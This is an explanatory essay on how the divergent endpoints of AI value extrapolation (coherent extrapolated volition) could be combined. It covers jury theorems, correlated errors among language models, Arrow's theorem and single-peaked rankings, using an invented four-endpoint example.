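# Combining the Divergent Endpoints of Value Extrapolation: Voting Rules, Normalization, Bargaining and Moral Parliaments

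## Why extrapolated values diverge and what combining them involves

Value extrapolation is a proposal about what a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) should aim at. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected for longer, and act on that rather than on their present wishes, which rest partly on ignorance and haste. Reflection can start from different places and take different turns. If it ends in different values, somebody must decide how to combine them to determine what the AI does. Most methods for doing this come from voting theory, the economics of bargaining, and philosophers' work on how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, and few of their inventors had AI in mind.

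### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known form of the proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky (2004) introduces it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision, but in an obvious sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. The gap between decision and volition is small in this case, but it would be enormous if Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI and the question were what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. Fred would need years of schooling before he could answer, and Yudkowsky notes that different possible courses of Fred's life would probably lead him to write different AIs.

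For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky's target is what people would want under four conditions: if they had more knowledge, could think more quickly, came closer to their own ideals of themselves, and had spent longer maturing in one another's company. Under the third condition, if Fred plans a murder out of hatred but also hopes to outgrow hatred, the extrapolation follows his hope. Under the fourth, the AI models people influencing one another rather than reflecting alone. The AI then acts where the extrapolated wishes converge and cohere.

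Yudkowsky did not expect people's extrapolated volitions to agree on everything, and he proposed three measures of the difficulty: spread, muddle and distance. Spread is unpredictability. An extrapolated person might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on chance events or on facts that would take too much computation to work out. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse the banana if it came and complain if it did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person's present self. Coherence is strong agreement, without strong opposition, among many people whose volitions are neither muddled nor spread on the point at issue. It differs from a majority vote, since a weak and muddled preference in 60% of humanity might be outweighed by a strong, clear one in 10%. The scheme is also cautious, requiring less agreement to prevent something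 than to steer towards one specific future. When spread and muddle grow too great, the young AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down.

Yudkowsky's essay gives no formula for weighing strength against number of people. He called the three measures ad hoc and later demoted the rules about agreement, arguing that a starting procedure that demands compromise is too hard to replace with a better one.

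A later statement of the idea, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, mostly has the AI refrain from acting where extrapolated people disagree. If they agree that they do not want a runaway machine to destroy them but disagree about the best pizza toppings, the AI should stop the machine and leave the choice of toppings to them. This works unless people must share an outcome. For those cases, Arbital offers the analogy of two people who ask for juice when you can bring only one kind. You first look for a kind that both like. If there is none, you flip a coin to decide whom to favor and bring a kind which that person likes and the other is lukewarm about. Flipping the coin is already a crude method of combining their values.

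Some critics doubt that extrapolated values would cohere much. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, object that CEV treats moral disagreement as a product of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses our best selves would reject. They argue that real societies contain disagreements that no argument removes, and hold together through norms, courts and legislatures. This objection applies more to the hopes behind CEV than to its details, since the 2004 essay has terms for people whose values stay apart, and Arbital calls it unlikely that every human embodies the same moral questions. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal to build AI around human flourishing, does not assume that extrapolation reaches a coherent endpoint. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that an AI that takes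 its standard from extrapolated wishes depends on a full solution to the problem of extrapolation, which nobody has. The theory of combining values assumes such a solution and addresses what would still have to be decided.

### Why runs end apart

A run is one execution of an extrapolation procedure, with its own starting point, order of considerations and random choices. Its endpoint is the set of values at which it stops. Different runs may start from different people, but one person can also have many runs. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects that each person will be able to run billions of personal reflections from different starting points and by different methods, each simulating millions of years of thought.

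The most obvious source of divergence is whose values are extrapolated. Extrapolation removes factual errors and plain mistakes of reasoning, which cause a good deal of moral disagreement. Two people may differ over legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences from it. Forethought accepts this but argues that much disagreement would remain. People who now agree on health, wealth and autonomy often value them as means to different ends, and small differences between those ends can become large once technology can pursue each to its limit. A life optimised for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, which is a poor result for anyone who thinks a good life consists in satisfied preferences. Even two people who both arrive at classical utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total of pleasure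 over pain, would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

All this is most persuasive if there are no moral facts independent of what people think. If there are such facts, people reflecting from many starting points might find them, although Forethought doubts that they would then be willing to act on what they found.

The order in which a person meets arguments can also affect where their values end up. Suppose they first hear a strong case that only conscious experiences have value, and accept it. If they then hear an argument for preserving wild places that no creature will ever see, they have little reason to accept it, because their new view gives such places no value. In the reverse order, they already value wild places when they hear the claim about experiences, and they count that attachment as evidence against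 it. Neither order need involve an error. Forethought's list of free parameters, the settings that consistency and good information leave open, includes which arguments a reflecting person finds persuasive and how much weight early intuitions get relative to a theory's simplicity.

Extrapolated values can also depend on when the extrapolation stops. Baum (2020) notes in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers must choose how long the idealization runs and whether people reflect alone or in a group. A longer run is not clearly better. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning about the harm of coming into existence led him to conclude that humanity should die out after the present generation. A run that stopped at common sense would presumably have reached a different conclusion. Yudkowsky had a related worry about long extrapolations,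 which was that a volition extrapolated far enough becomes incomprehensible to the person it belongs to.

Yudkowsky also allowed that different satisfactory definitions of volition might lead to different self-consistent results. He thought any of them would do, as long as the world turned out to be a nice place to live. That is reasonable if the endpoints differ over details, but it doesn't help if the future that is best by one endpoint's values is worst by another's.

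### Rankings, numbers and lotteries

Combining endpoints starts with a list of options to choose from, which can be courses of action or whole futures. An ordinal endpoint only ranks the options, while a cardinal endpoint also measures how much better one option is than another, using its own numerical scale.

Such numbers get their meaning from lotteries, which assign a probability to each option. A lottery's value is the sum of the options' numbers, each multiplied by its probability. If an endpoint puts A at 10, B at 3 and C at 0, a 30% chance of A with C otherwise is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, the same as B for certain. The 3 means only that the endpoint is indifferent between that lottery and B. Doubling every number or adding 50 to each preserves this indifference, and in general *u* and *au* + *b* describe the same endpoint whenever *a* is greater than 0. A 10 from one endpoint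 is therefore not the same quantity as a 10 from another, just as 10 degrees Celsius is not the same temperature as 10 degrees Fahrenheit.

Each endpoint also has a weight, which is its share of influence, and the weights sum to 1. The weight may be the endpoint's share of the runs (40 runs in 100 give 0.40) or someone's credence in the endpoint, meaning their degree of confidence in it. An aggregation rule takes the endpoints and their weights and returns a choice, a ranking or a lottery over the options. Arbital's coin, for example, returns a lottery.

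### Evidence about one answer, or parties with a claim

The meaning of an endpoint's weight depends on whether one treats the endpoint as evidence or as a party, standing for someone with a claim to be served. If endpoints are evidence, there is one right answer, the runs are fallible attempts to find it, and 40 runs that agree are like 40 readings from the same instrument. An endpoint with little weight is then probably a mistake, and the AI wrongs nobody by ignoring it. If endpoints are parties, a weight is the size of a claim, and a minority that gets nothing has grounds for complaint whether or not it is right about anything.

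Baum lists several reasons for building an AI on the combined views of society, and two of them closely match these readings. The "wise crowd" justification is that combining many people's views gives better results than using one person's. The procedural justification is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The two conflict because "better results" requires a standard that does not come from the crowd, and the procedural justification was meant to avoid imposing one. A designer who treats agreement between runs as a sign of truth also needs an independent standard, because there must be something for the runs to be right about, and the procedure must tend to find it.

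When the runs start from different people, it is natural to treat their endpoints as parties. Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating all of humankind because he thought programmers do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. Treating the endpoints as parties is stranger when all the runs start from one person, because there is only one actual person to serve and the hundred reflective selves are hypothetical. More runs will not settle whether those selves have claims on the actual self or only advice to offer.

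The literature on moral uncertainty mostly takes the first reading. It addresses how to act when one has, say, 60% credence that one moral theory is true and 40% that another is. This approach carries over well to extrapolation if the runs disagree because some of them went wrong, but less well if they disagree even though none did. Participants in discussions of the moral parliament, an arrangement in which delegates for each theory bargain and vote, have suggested that it also suits people who remain undecided after full reflection. If there are no independent moral facts, someone could weigh every consideration and still find no answer obvious. Such a person would use the parliament to accommodate several values at once, rather than to hedge against error. The voting could work in the same way, but any particular voting rule would need a new justification, since it could no longer be judged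 by its accuracy.

### Baum's three decisions

On either reading, before there is any combined result, somebody has to decide whose views count, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. Baum calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation.

Who has standing is already contentious for living people, with children and violent criminals as the usual hard cases, and it is harder to settle for future generations, animals, and AIs that can copy themselves until they outnumber everyone else. In extrapolation, designers decide standing by choosing which starting points to run and how many runs each gets. Giving one person's outlook 40 runs and another's 35 is therefore a decision about standing, even if the resulting weights look like data.

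Measurement includes the whole extrapolation procedure and the choice between recording values as rankings or as numbers. To show how much measurement can matter, Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future. The annual rates at which people discounted later gains and losses ranged from −6%, which makes the future count for more than the present, to infinity, which makes it count for nothing. Much of this variation seems to come from differences in how the studies measured the rates. The results of measurement are then used in aggregation. Strength of preference can settle a conflict that rankings leave open, but only if strengths can be compared between individuals. Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade against anything. When two such values conflict, both are in effect infinitely strong, so comparing their strengths can't settle the conflict.

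Baum concludes that society has no single aggregate ethical view for an AI to discover. It has many, depending on how designers settle the three decisions, and acting on some of them could be catastrophic. Designers also can't leave these decisions to the AI, because it needs them settled before it can work out an aggregate view. Similarly, women first got the vote in the United States when men, who already had it, voted to extend it to them.

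Yudkowsky replies to such worries that the first procedure need only be good enough to let humanity choose its replacement. This answers the fear that the first procedure would make an early mistake permanent, but the first vote would still take place under the first rule. Yudkowsky admits that the choice of mechanism matters even when the programmers are nice and include everybody.

### The four-endpoint example

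An invented example will make the differences between rules visible. An AI carries out 100 runs, which may start from one person or from a hundred, and they stop at four endpoints. The options are four futures:

- A, the human future. People stay biologically much as they are, live well on Earth and a few nearby worlds, and leave the rest of the universe empty.
- B, the shared future. Humans keep a region of their own, and many new kinds of mind settle everywhere else, each kind living in its own way.
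- C, the happy future. Digital minds, designed for the greatest possible happiness, replace humans and fill every galaxy within reach.
- D, the long shot. Nearly all resources go into one vast physics project that has a minute chance of creating value without limit, and a modest population of humans and digital minds tends it.

| Endpoint | What matters most | Runs | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
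| E1 | Human life in its familiar form | 40 | 0.40 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| E2 | The total of happiness, in whatever minds | 35 | 0.35 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| E3 | Flourishing minds in great numbers, preferably varied | 24 | 0.24 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| E4 | Any chance of unlimited value | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1,000,000 |

Without the numbers, we know only how each endpoint ranks the four options, from best to worst: A, B, D, C for E1; C, B, D, A for E2; B, C, A, D for E3; and D, C, B, A for E4. The numbers also show that E1 and E2 both put B far below their favourite, while E3 puts C only slightly below B. E4 values C for certain no more than a gamble with a 1 in 500,000 chance of D and A otherwise. E4 is a fanatical endpoint, meaning one with very little weight and very large stakes.

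Different aggregation rules will select different options from this table, even though the runs behind it are the same. Each row has its own scale, so the million in the last row shows only how far D stands above the other options for E4, not that D matters more to E4 than A does to E1. Any rule that adds the numbers in a column must first make the rows comparable.

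## When a majority of runs is evidence of the right answer

The simplest way to use the four-endpoint example is to ignore the numbers and count runs. The 40 runs that ended at E1 and the 24 that ended at E3 rank B, the shared future, above C, the happy future. The other 36 rank C higher. If one of these futures is better, and each run is a fallible attempt to find out which, a 64–36 majority looks like good evidence for B. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a run is right and whether runs tend to be wrong together.

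### The Condorcet jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting majorities comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. The Condorcet jury theorem assumes that there are two answers, one of them correct, and that every voter has the same probability *p*, above one half, of choosing the correct one. It also assumes that voters are independent, so learning that one was wrong doesn't change the probability that the others were. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (kept odd to avoid ties) and approaches 1 (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

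The reason is the law of large numbers. Each voter is like a toss of a coin biased towards the truth, and over many tosses the share of correct ones settles close to *p*. If 101 independent runs are each right with probability 0.6, the share of correct runs averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The majority is wrong only if that share falls below half, which is about two standard deviations below the average. Adding up the exact probabilities of 51 to 101 correct runs gives the majority about a 98% chance of being right. If each run is right with probability 0.4, that chance is about 2%. A majority vote over many runs therefore magnifies whatever tendency the individual runs have, including a tendency to be wrong.

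These assumptions give an extreme result for the 64–36 split. Suppose B and C start out equally likely to be the better future and each run is right with probability 0.6. Each run for B multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each run for C divides them by 1.5. B has 28 more runs than C, so the odds are 1.5²⁸, or about 85,000 to 1.

Runs may also differ in reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the most accurate rule for independent voters then gives each a weight that rises with reliability and is negative for voters who are right less than half the time. The weight is proportional to the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the voter's probability of being right, so one run that is right 90% of the time outweighs five that are right 60% of the time. If endpoints are evidence, an endpoint's share of the runs is the proper weight only when the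 runs are equally reliable.

### Runs that go wrong together

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. In papers from 1992 onwards, Krishna Ladha showed that shared information and other common causes correlate jurors' votes even when no juror influences another. Dietrich and Spiekermann build on this work in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2012). They imagine a government that asks economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and prevents them from talking to one another. The economists still read the same figures and use the same theories. If the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will make the same mistake.

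The cost of this can be put in a formula. Let *r* be the average correlation between two runs' being right, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. Among *n* runs, the share that are right has a variance of

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For *m* independent runs the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent runs:

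*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 100 runs and *r* = 0.1, *m* is 100/10.9, or about 9. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, so at this correlation even a million runs would count as no more than ten independent runs. If B's lead of 28 runs shrinks in the same proportion, it is worth about 2.6 independent runs, and the odds for B fall from 85,000:1 to roughly 3:1.

The effective number describes how much the share of correct runs varies, but it isn't enough to determine how often the majority is right, which depends on what the runs have in common. Suppose a shared assumption is misleading with probability 0.2. Each run is right with probability 0.3 if the assumption is misleading and 0.7 otherwise, so a single run is right with probability 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62. If 101 runs with that reliability were independent, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Because these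 runs share the assumption, their majority is almost always right when it is harmless and almost always wrong when it is misleading. The majority is therefore right about 80% of the time, and adding more runs cannot raise that above 80%.

A bigger majority doesn't help either. In both situations about 70 runs in 100 agree with one another, and the count doesn't show whether they agree on the truth or on the mistake. Splits of 64–36 and 90–10 for B therefore give the same odds, 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1.

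*Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on how groups of fallible problem-solvers become reliable, states the general rule that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that shared factors have pushed individual reliability below one half. The average correlation in the case above is about 0.11, but another shared factor could produce the same correlation and the same average reliability with no such ceiling on the majority's accuracy. For example, each run might be 0.52 reliable with probability 0.72 and 0.88 reliable otherwise. The majority of 101 runs would then be right only about 75% of the time, but the majority of 10,001 would be right almost every time.

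Adding voters can make the majority less accurate. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, each voter is right with probability 0.99 on the easy half of problems and 0.49 on the difficult half. A single voter is right 74% of the time, but the majority of a very large group is right only about half the time, because it is almost always wrong on the difficult problems. Their theorem rules this out by assuming that voters' reliability exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups then do at least as well as smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off at the share of problems on which voters are right more than half the time, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time.

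Extrapolation runs probably have more in common with each other than the economists do. If one AI model carries them all out, they share its training data, including the gaps and distortions. They also share the prompt that frames the task and the designer's idea of reflection, such as how far a simple theory may override a strong intuition. Random choices and different orders of argument make the runs differ only in ways the designer thought of.

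### How often AI models make the same mistakes

The closest evidence on how often such runs would make the same errors comes from language models answering questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on about 12,000. When two models in the smaller group both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the larger group, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

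Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated errors weaken a majority vote. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but these models reached 72%, practically the same as the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the annotators disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of the items. That makes the test a less clear measure of accuracy, but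 also more like a disagreement about values.

More capable models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. The errors of three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority was still right 93% of the time because each model was right more than 90% of the time. Adding weaker models to a larger panel of leading ones roughly doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, but the combined panel's majority was less accurate than the three models' majority.

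One comparison in this study, between two copies of a small model that differed only in their random training seed, is especially close to repeated extrapolation. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second copy raised the panel's effective number by only 0.11. If the errors of extrapolation runs had a correlation of 0.37, a hundred runs would carry the information of fewer than three independent ones.

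Shared errors can make a majority worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The majority was right on 84% of them and the best model on 91%, although at least one model was right on 98%. Voting can still help when every voter uses the same model. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers built on one model identified members of the public in recordings of city council meetings. Each classifier received its input in a different form, and between 24% and 30% of each one's errors were errors that neither of the others made. That was enough for the majority, which scored 88%, to beat all three. This suggests that varying how a run's starting point and arguments are presented may help more than repeating the run with new random choices.

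### Letting runs confer

Runs could also discuss their conclusions before the count, much as people influence one another in Yudkowsky's version of extrapolation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion has two opposing effects in human groups. It gives people more evidence and arguments, which usually improves their judgment, but it also gives their votes more causes in common. Groups whose members already know and think much the same things gain little from discussion.

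Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested what happens when copies of one language model discuss moral dilemmas. Working alone, six models first rated how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for a greater benefit, on a scale from 1 to 7. Copies of the same model then talked in pairs or threes for six rounds, trying to reach a shared judgment. Afterward, each copy gave a private reflection and rating.

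The groups approved of breaking the rule more than the single models did. The effect came from personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others, where conferring multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. In impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a danger by flipping a switch, ratings did not change significantly. All six models shifted on the personal dilemmas, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three.

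Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because discussion makes them more sensitive to consequences. The models shifted for more varied reasons. Groups of Llama 3.3 copies, for instance, also became more accepting of some actions with the worst overall outcomes, which is hard to explain as better moral reasoning.

These were short discussions between copies that started with the same outlook, so the size of the effect may not carry over to long extrapolations. But they show that discussion can move every participant the same way without any new evidence. If extrapolation runs behaved similarly, some that would have ended at E1, the endpoint that values familiar human life, might end at E2, which values total happiness. The growing agreement would then look like evidence for E2, even though the discussion format had partly caused it. A designer can at least record each run's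 endpoint before the runs confer, and treat the later count as one further result rather than a hundred.

### Voting rules as estimates of the truth

Majority voting settles a choice between two options, but with more options there are several ways to count the votes. Treating votes as evidence suggests how to choose a counting method. We first specify, for each option, how likely a voter would be to submit each possible ranking if that option were the best. We then pick the option that makes the submitted rankings most probable, which statisticians call the maximum-likelihood estimate.

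Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, credits Peyton Young with showing that the Borda and Kemeny rules can be statistical estimators of the right answer. The Borda rule gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. Its winner is the best estimate of the best option if voters rank that option above any given rival with a fixed probability greater than one half, but order the rivals at random. The Kemeny rule estimates the whole correct ranking by choosing the one that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs of options. Plurality, which counts only first choices, also becomes nearly certain to select the correct option when there are enough independent and equally reliable voters, if each is more likely to pick the correct option than any single wrong one. With four possible futures, it is enough for each voter to pick the right one 30%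 of the time and no wrong one more than 25% of the time.

Pivato also proves that a voting rule picks the most probable answer, under some pattern of errors and some prior beliefs, if and only if it is a scoring rule. In a scoring rule, each vote gives points to the possible outcomes, and the highest total wins. Many rules can therefore be described as estimators, but that is a reason to use one only if the runs actually err in the pattern it requires. These calculations again assume that voters are independent once the truth is fixed.

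### When there is no separate answer to find

The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, and Dietrich and Spiekermann require that answer to be a fact that does not depend on the votes. This excludes the view that an option is right because the procedure selected it. Moral facts independent of human thought would meet this requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so would a standard that a society had constructed for itself before the vote.

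An extrapolation procedure might have one definite result if a computer carried it out in full, while actual runs take shortcuts that sometimes produce a different result. The correct answer is then the result of the full procedure, and a majority of runs can be evidence about it whether or not that result is morally right.

But if the full procedure can itself end at E1 or E2, depending on which argument comes first, neither result is a mistake and the jury theorem does not support majority rule. A hundred runs can still estimate the share of all possible runs that ends at each endpoint, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points for a share of 40% if the runs are independent. A million runs would make the estimate very precise but would give no reason to think that the most common endpoint is the right one.

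A version of the theorem can also apply when the runs start from different people and each run estimates what would be best for its own person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under similar assumptions about reliability and independence, the majority tends to pick the option that is best for most of those people. That option may not be the right collective choice, because being best for most people doesn't account for how much each person stands to gain or lose.

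Without a correct answer, majority rule needs a defence based on fairness. May's (1952) *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* gives the standard one for two options, proving that majority rule is the only method that always returns a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single voter's change of mind break a tie. None of these conditions concerns whether the result is correct. Treating voters alike is an attractive requirement if the hundred runs start from a hundred people, but it is harder to justify if they all start from one. Counting every run equally also favours whichever outlook the designer runs most often, and near-duplicate endpoints raise the same problem. May's theorem covers only two options, and with three or more, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

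### Checks on an actual set of runs

A designer who wants to treat a majority of runs as evidence can test several of the assumptions. One way is to mix in questions whose answers are known, as Hossain and colleagues do with a small set of trusted examples. For extrapolation, these could include questions of fact and logic, or the designer could plant a factual error in the starting outlook and check which runs remove it. Recording which runs get which questions right lets the designer estimate their reliability, average correlation and effective number. Contested questions of value may be harder than anything in the test set, so the runs are probably less reliable on them than the test suggests.

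Kohli adds two checks on the correlation. The first divides the number of voters by the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations, which gives a second estimate of the effective number without assuming roughly equal correlations between all pairs. For the nine models it gave 2.16, against 2.18 from the formula. The second check tests how much of the correlation arises because some questions are hard for everyone. Shuffling each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty keeps its error rate but removes any correlation with the other models that difficulty doesn't explain. This lowered the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty explained little of it.

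An average can also hide a group of runs that fail together. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors concentrate in such a group, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. Comparing error rates by model, prompt and starting point is therefore worthwhile before relying on one figure for the whole set.

The most direct test for a shared assumption is to repeat the runs with one shared ingredient changed at a time, such as using another company's model, having someone else write the prompt, or adopting a different account of good reflection. If B beats C by 64 to 36 with one model and loses by a similar margin with another, the result depends on the choice of model, and more runs of either model will not show whether B or C is right. If B wins under every variation, the evidence for it is stronger, although an assumption common to all the variations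 could still explain the wins.

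## Arrow's theorem and what rankings alone cannot settle

With only two options, a majority of runs always gives an answer, except when there is a tie. With three or more it may not. Take three endpoints of equal weight that rank three options in rotation:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Whichever option the AI chooses, rankings with two thirds of the weight place one particular alternative above it. This is a majority cycle, which Condorcet described in the same 1785 work as the jury theorem.

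Three rankings in rotation produce a cycle whenever each has less than half the weight, even if the weights are unequal. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) treat moral theories as voters whose votes count in proportion to someone's credence in them, and give an example with credences of 30%, 30% and 40%. They think the favourite of the 40% theory should win, because each option comes first, second and third once across the three rankings, so only the credences distinguish them. With equal weights, renaming A as B, B as C, and C as A gives the same three rankings in a different order. A rule that treats all endpoints alike and all options alike must therefore declare a tie or draw lots.

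The four-endpoint example has no cycle. B beats A by 60 runs to 40, C by 64 to 36 and D by 99 to 1. C beats A by 60 to 40 and D by 59 to 41, and A beats D by 64 to 36, so the majority ranking is B, C, A, D. But suppose the 35 runs at E2, which values total happiness, concluded that many of the new minds in B would be miserable, and moved A from last place to second. E2's ranking would then be C, A, B, D. Now A beats B by 75 to 25, B still beats C, and C still beats A. The majority preferences form a cycle because one endpoint moved one option in its ranking.

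In the original example, the options form a single order from B down to D, but in this altered example the top three form a loop and each of them beats D.

### Arrow's theorem

Earlier writers had studied particular voting rules one at a time. Kenneth Arrow, an economist who was then a graduate student, instead listed conditions that a good rule might meet and asked which rules meet them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their standard form, which translates to endpoints as follows:

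- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result for every set of rankings in which the runs might end.
- Ordering: the result is a complete and transitive ranking. It compares every pair of options, possibly as ties, and never cycles.
- Weak Pareto: if every endpoint ranks one option above another, so does the combined ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined ranking of two options depends only on how each endpoint ranks those two.
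- Non-dictatorship: no endpoint gets its way on every pair of options whatever the other endpoints' rankings are.

Arrow proved that, with three or more options and at least two endpoints, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair fails only the ordering condition. The theorem also covers rules that give endpoints unequal weights, since non-dictatorship is a much weaker condition than equality. If E1 had 51% of the weight, weighted majority voting would make it a dictator in Arrow's sense. That would be a serious objection if the endpoints were parties, but a less serious one if they were evidence and E1 were the best-supported answer.

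Arrow's unrestricted domain condition suits extrapolation better than it suits moral theories. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a rule for weighing moral criteria need not handle every conceivable ranking. Extrapolation runs are more like Arrow's voters, because nobody knows in advance what endpoints they will reach. A designer could wait for the endpoints before choosing a rule, but could then pick whichever rule gave the result the designer wanted.

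### Why the conditions conflict

The proof uses decisive sets. A set of endpoints is decisive if, whenever all its members rank one option above another, the combined ranking does too, whatever the other endpoints' rankings are. By the Pareto condition, all the endpoints together form a decisive set. The proof shows that any decisive set with two or more members contains a smaller one. Repeating the argument eventually leaves a decisive set with one member, and that endpoint is a dictator.

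We first show that if a set of endpoints prevails on one pair of options when every other endpoint disagrees, it prevails on every pair. Suppose the set prevails in ranking A above B. Let its members rank the options A, B, C, and let every other endpoint rank B first, with A and C below it in either order. The combined ranking puts A above B because the set prevails on that pair, and B above C because every endpoint does. By transitivity, it also puts A above C. By independence, the comparison of A and C cannot depend on where any endpoint ranks B. The combined ranking therefore puts A above C whenever the set's members do, however the other endpoints rank those two. Similar steps extend the result to every other pair.

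Now split a decisive set into two groups and give the endpoints the rotating rankings:

- Group 1: A, B, C
- Group 2: C, A, B
- Everyone else: B, C, A

Both groups rank A above B, so the combined ranking does too. If the combined ranking also puts A above C, Group 1 has prevailed alone, because no one else ranks A above C. Otherwise, C is at least level with A and therefore above B, so Group 2 has prevailed alone, because no one else ranks C above B. Either way, one group has prevailed alone on one pair, so it is decisive on every pair.

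Much of the difficulty here comes from independence, because a rule that must rank each pair separately can't use the fact that the rankings rotate.

### Options that lie on a line

One way to avoid Arrow's result is to give up unrestricted domain. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities don't cycle when rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on a line so that each endpoint ranks options lower the farther they lie from its favourite on either side. With an odd number of equally weighted voters, which prevents ties, the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

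In the four-endpoint example, A, B and C lie on a line according to how much of the future belongs to minds unlike ours. 40 runs favour A, 24 favour B and 36 favour C, so B is both the median run's favourite and the majority winner. When rankings fit a line in this way, they are called single-peaked, and the middle of any three options is never anyone's last choice. Rotating rankings can't fit this pattern because each option comes last for someone, and Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that reordering the options along the line doesn't help. A, C and D don't fit on a line either, since E1 puts C last of the three, E2 puts A last and E3 puts D last. The full example still has no cycle, so single-peaked rankings are enough to prevent cycles but aren't necessary.

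Some political theorists have suggested that discussion makes rankings single-peaked by leading people to agree on what an issue is about, even if they still disagree about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that experiments comparing rankings before and after group deliberation are consistent with this idea, but that it needs more testing. Extrapolation runs would have to confer to get this benefit, which would make them less independent as evidence. Separate reflection could have the opposite effect by giving each run new things to care about. When options differ along several dimensions, majority voting usually has no stable winner. A designer therefore still needs a rule for cases where rankings aren't single-peaked.

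### Giving up independence

Most familiar rules for ranked votes violate independence. Plurality, which counts first choices, ranks A above C in the four-endpoint example by 40 to 35. Suppose E3 moved C just above B, a small change since it rates them 9 and 10. C would then have 59 first choices and overtake A, although no endpoint had changed its relative ranking of A and C.

Whether this is a fault depends on whether opinions about other options are really irrelevant. The political scientist Gerry Mackie gives the example of the 2000 US presidential election, where independence requires the collective ranking of Bush and Gore to ignore what voters thought of a third candidate, Ralph Nader. If endpoints are evidence, a run's view of a third option may also help to show which answer is right. The Borda count and the Kemeny rule both violate independence, but both can estimate the truth well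 under suitable patterns of error.

Another argument for independence is that rules without it give voters a reason to misreport their rankings. MacAskill and colleagues reply that moral theories can't lie, and they adopt the Borda count when theories only rank options. The reply also holds for extrapolation if the AI reads each endpoint directly, but not if agents with their own aims report the rankings.

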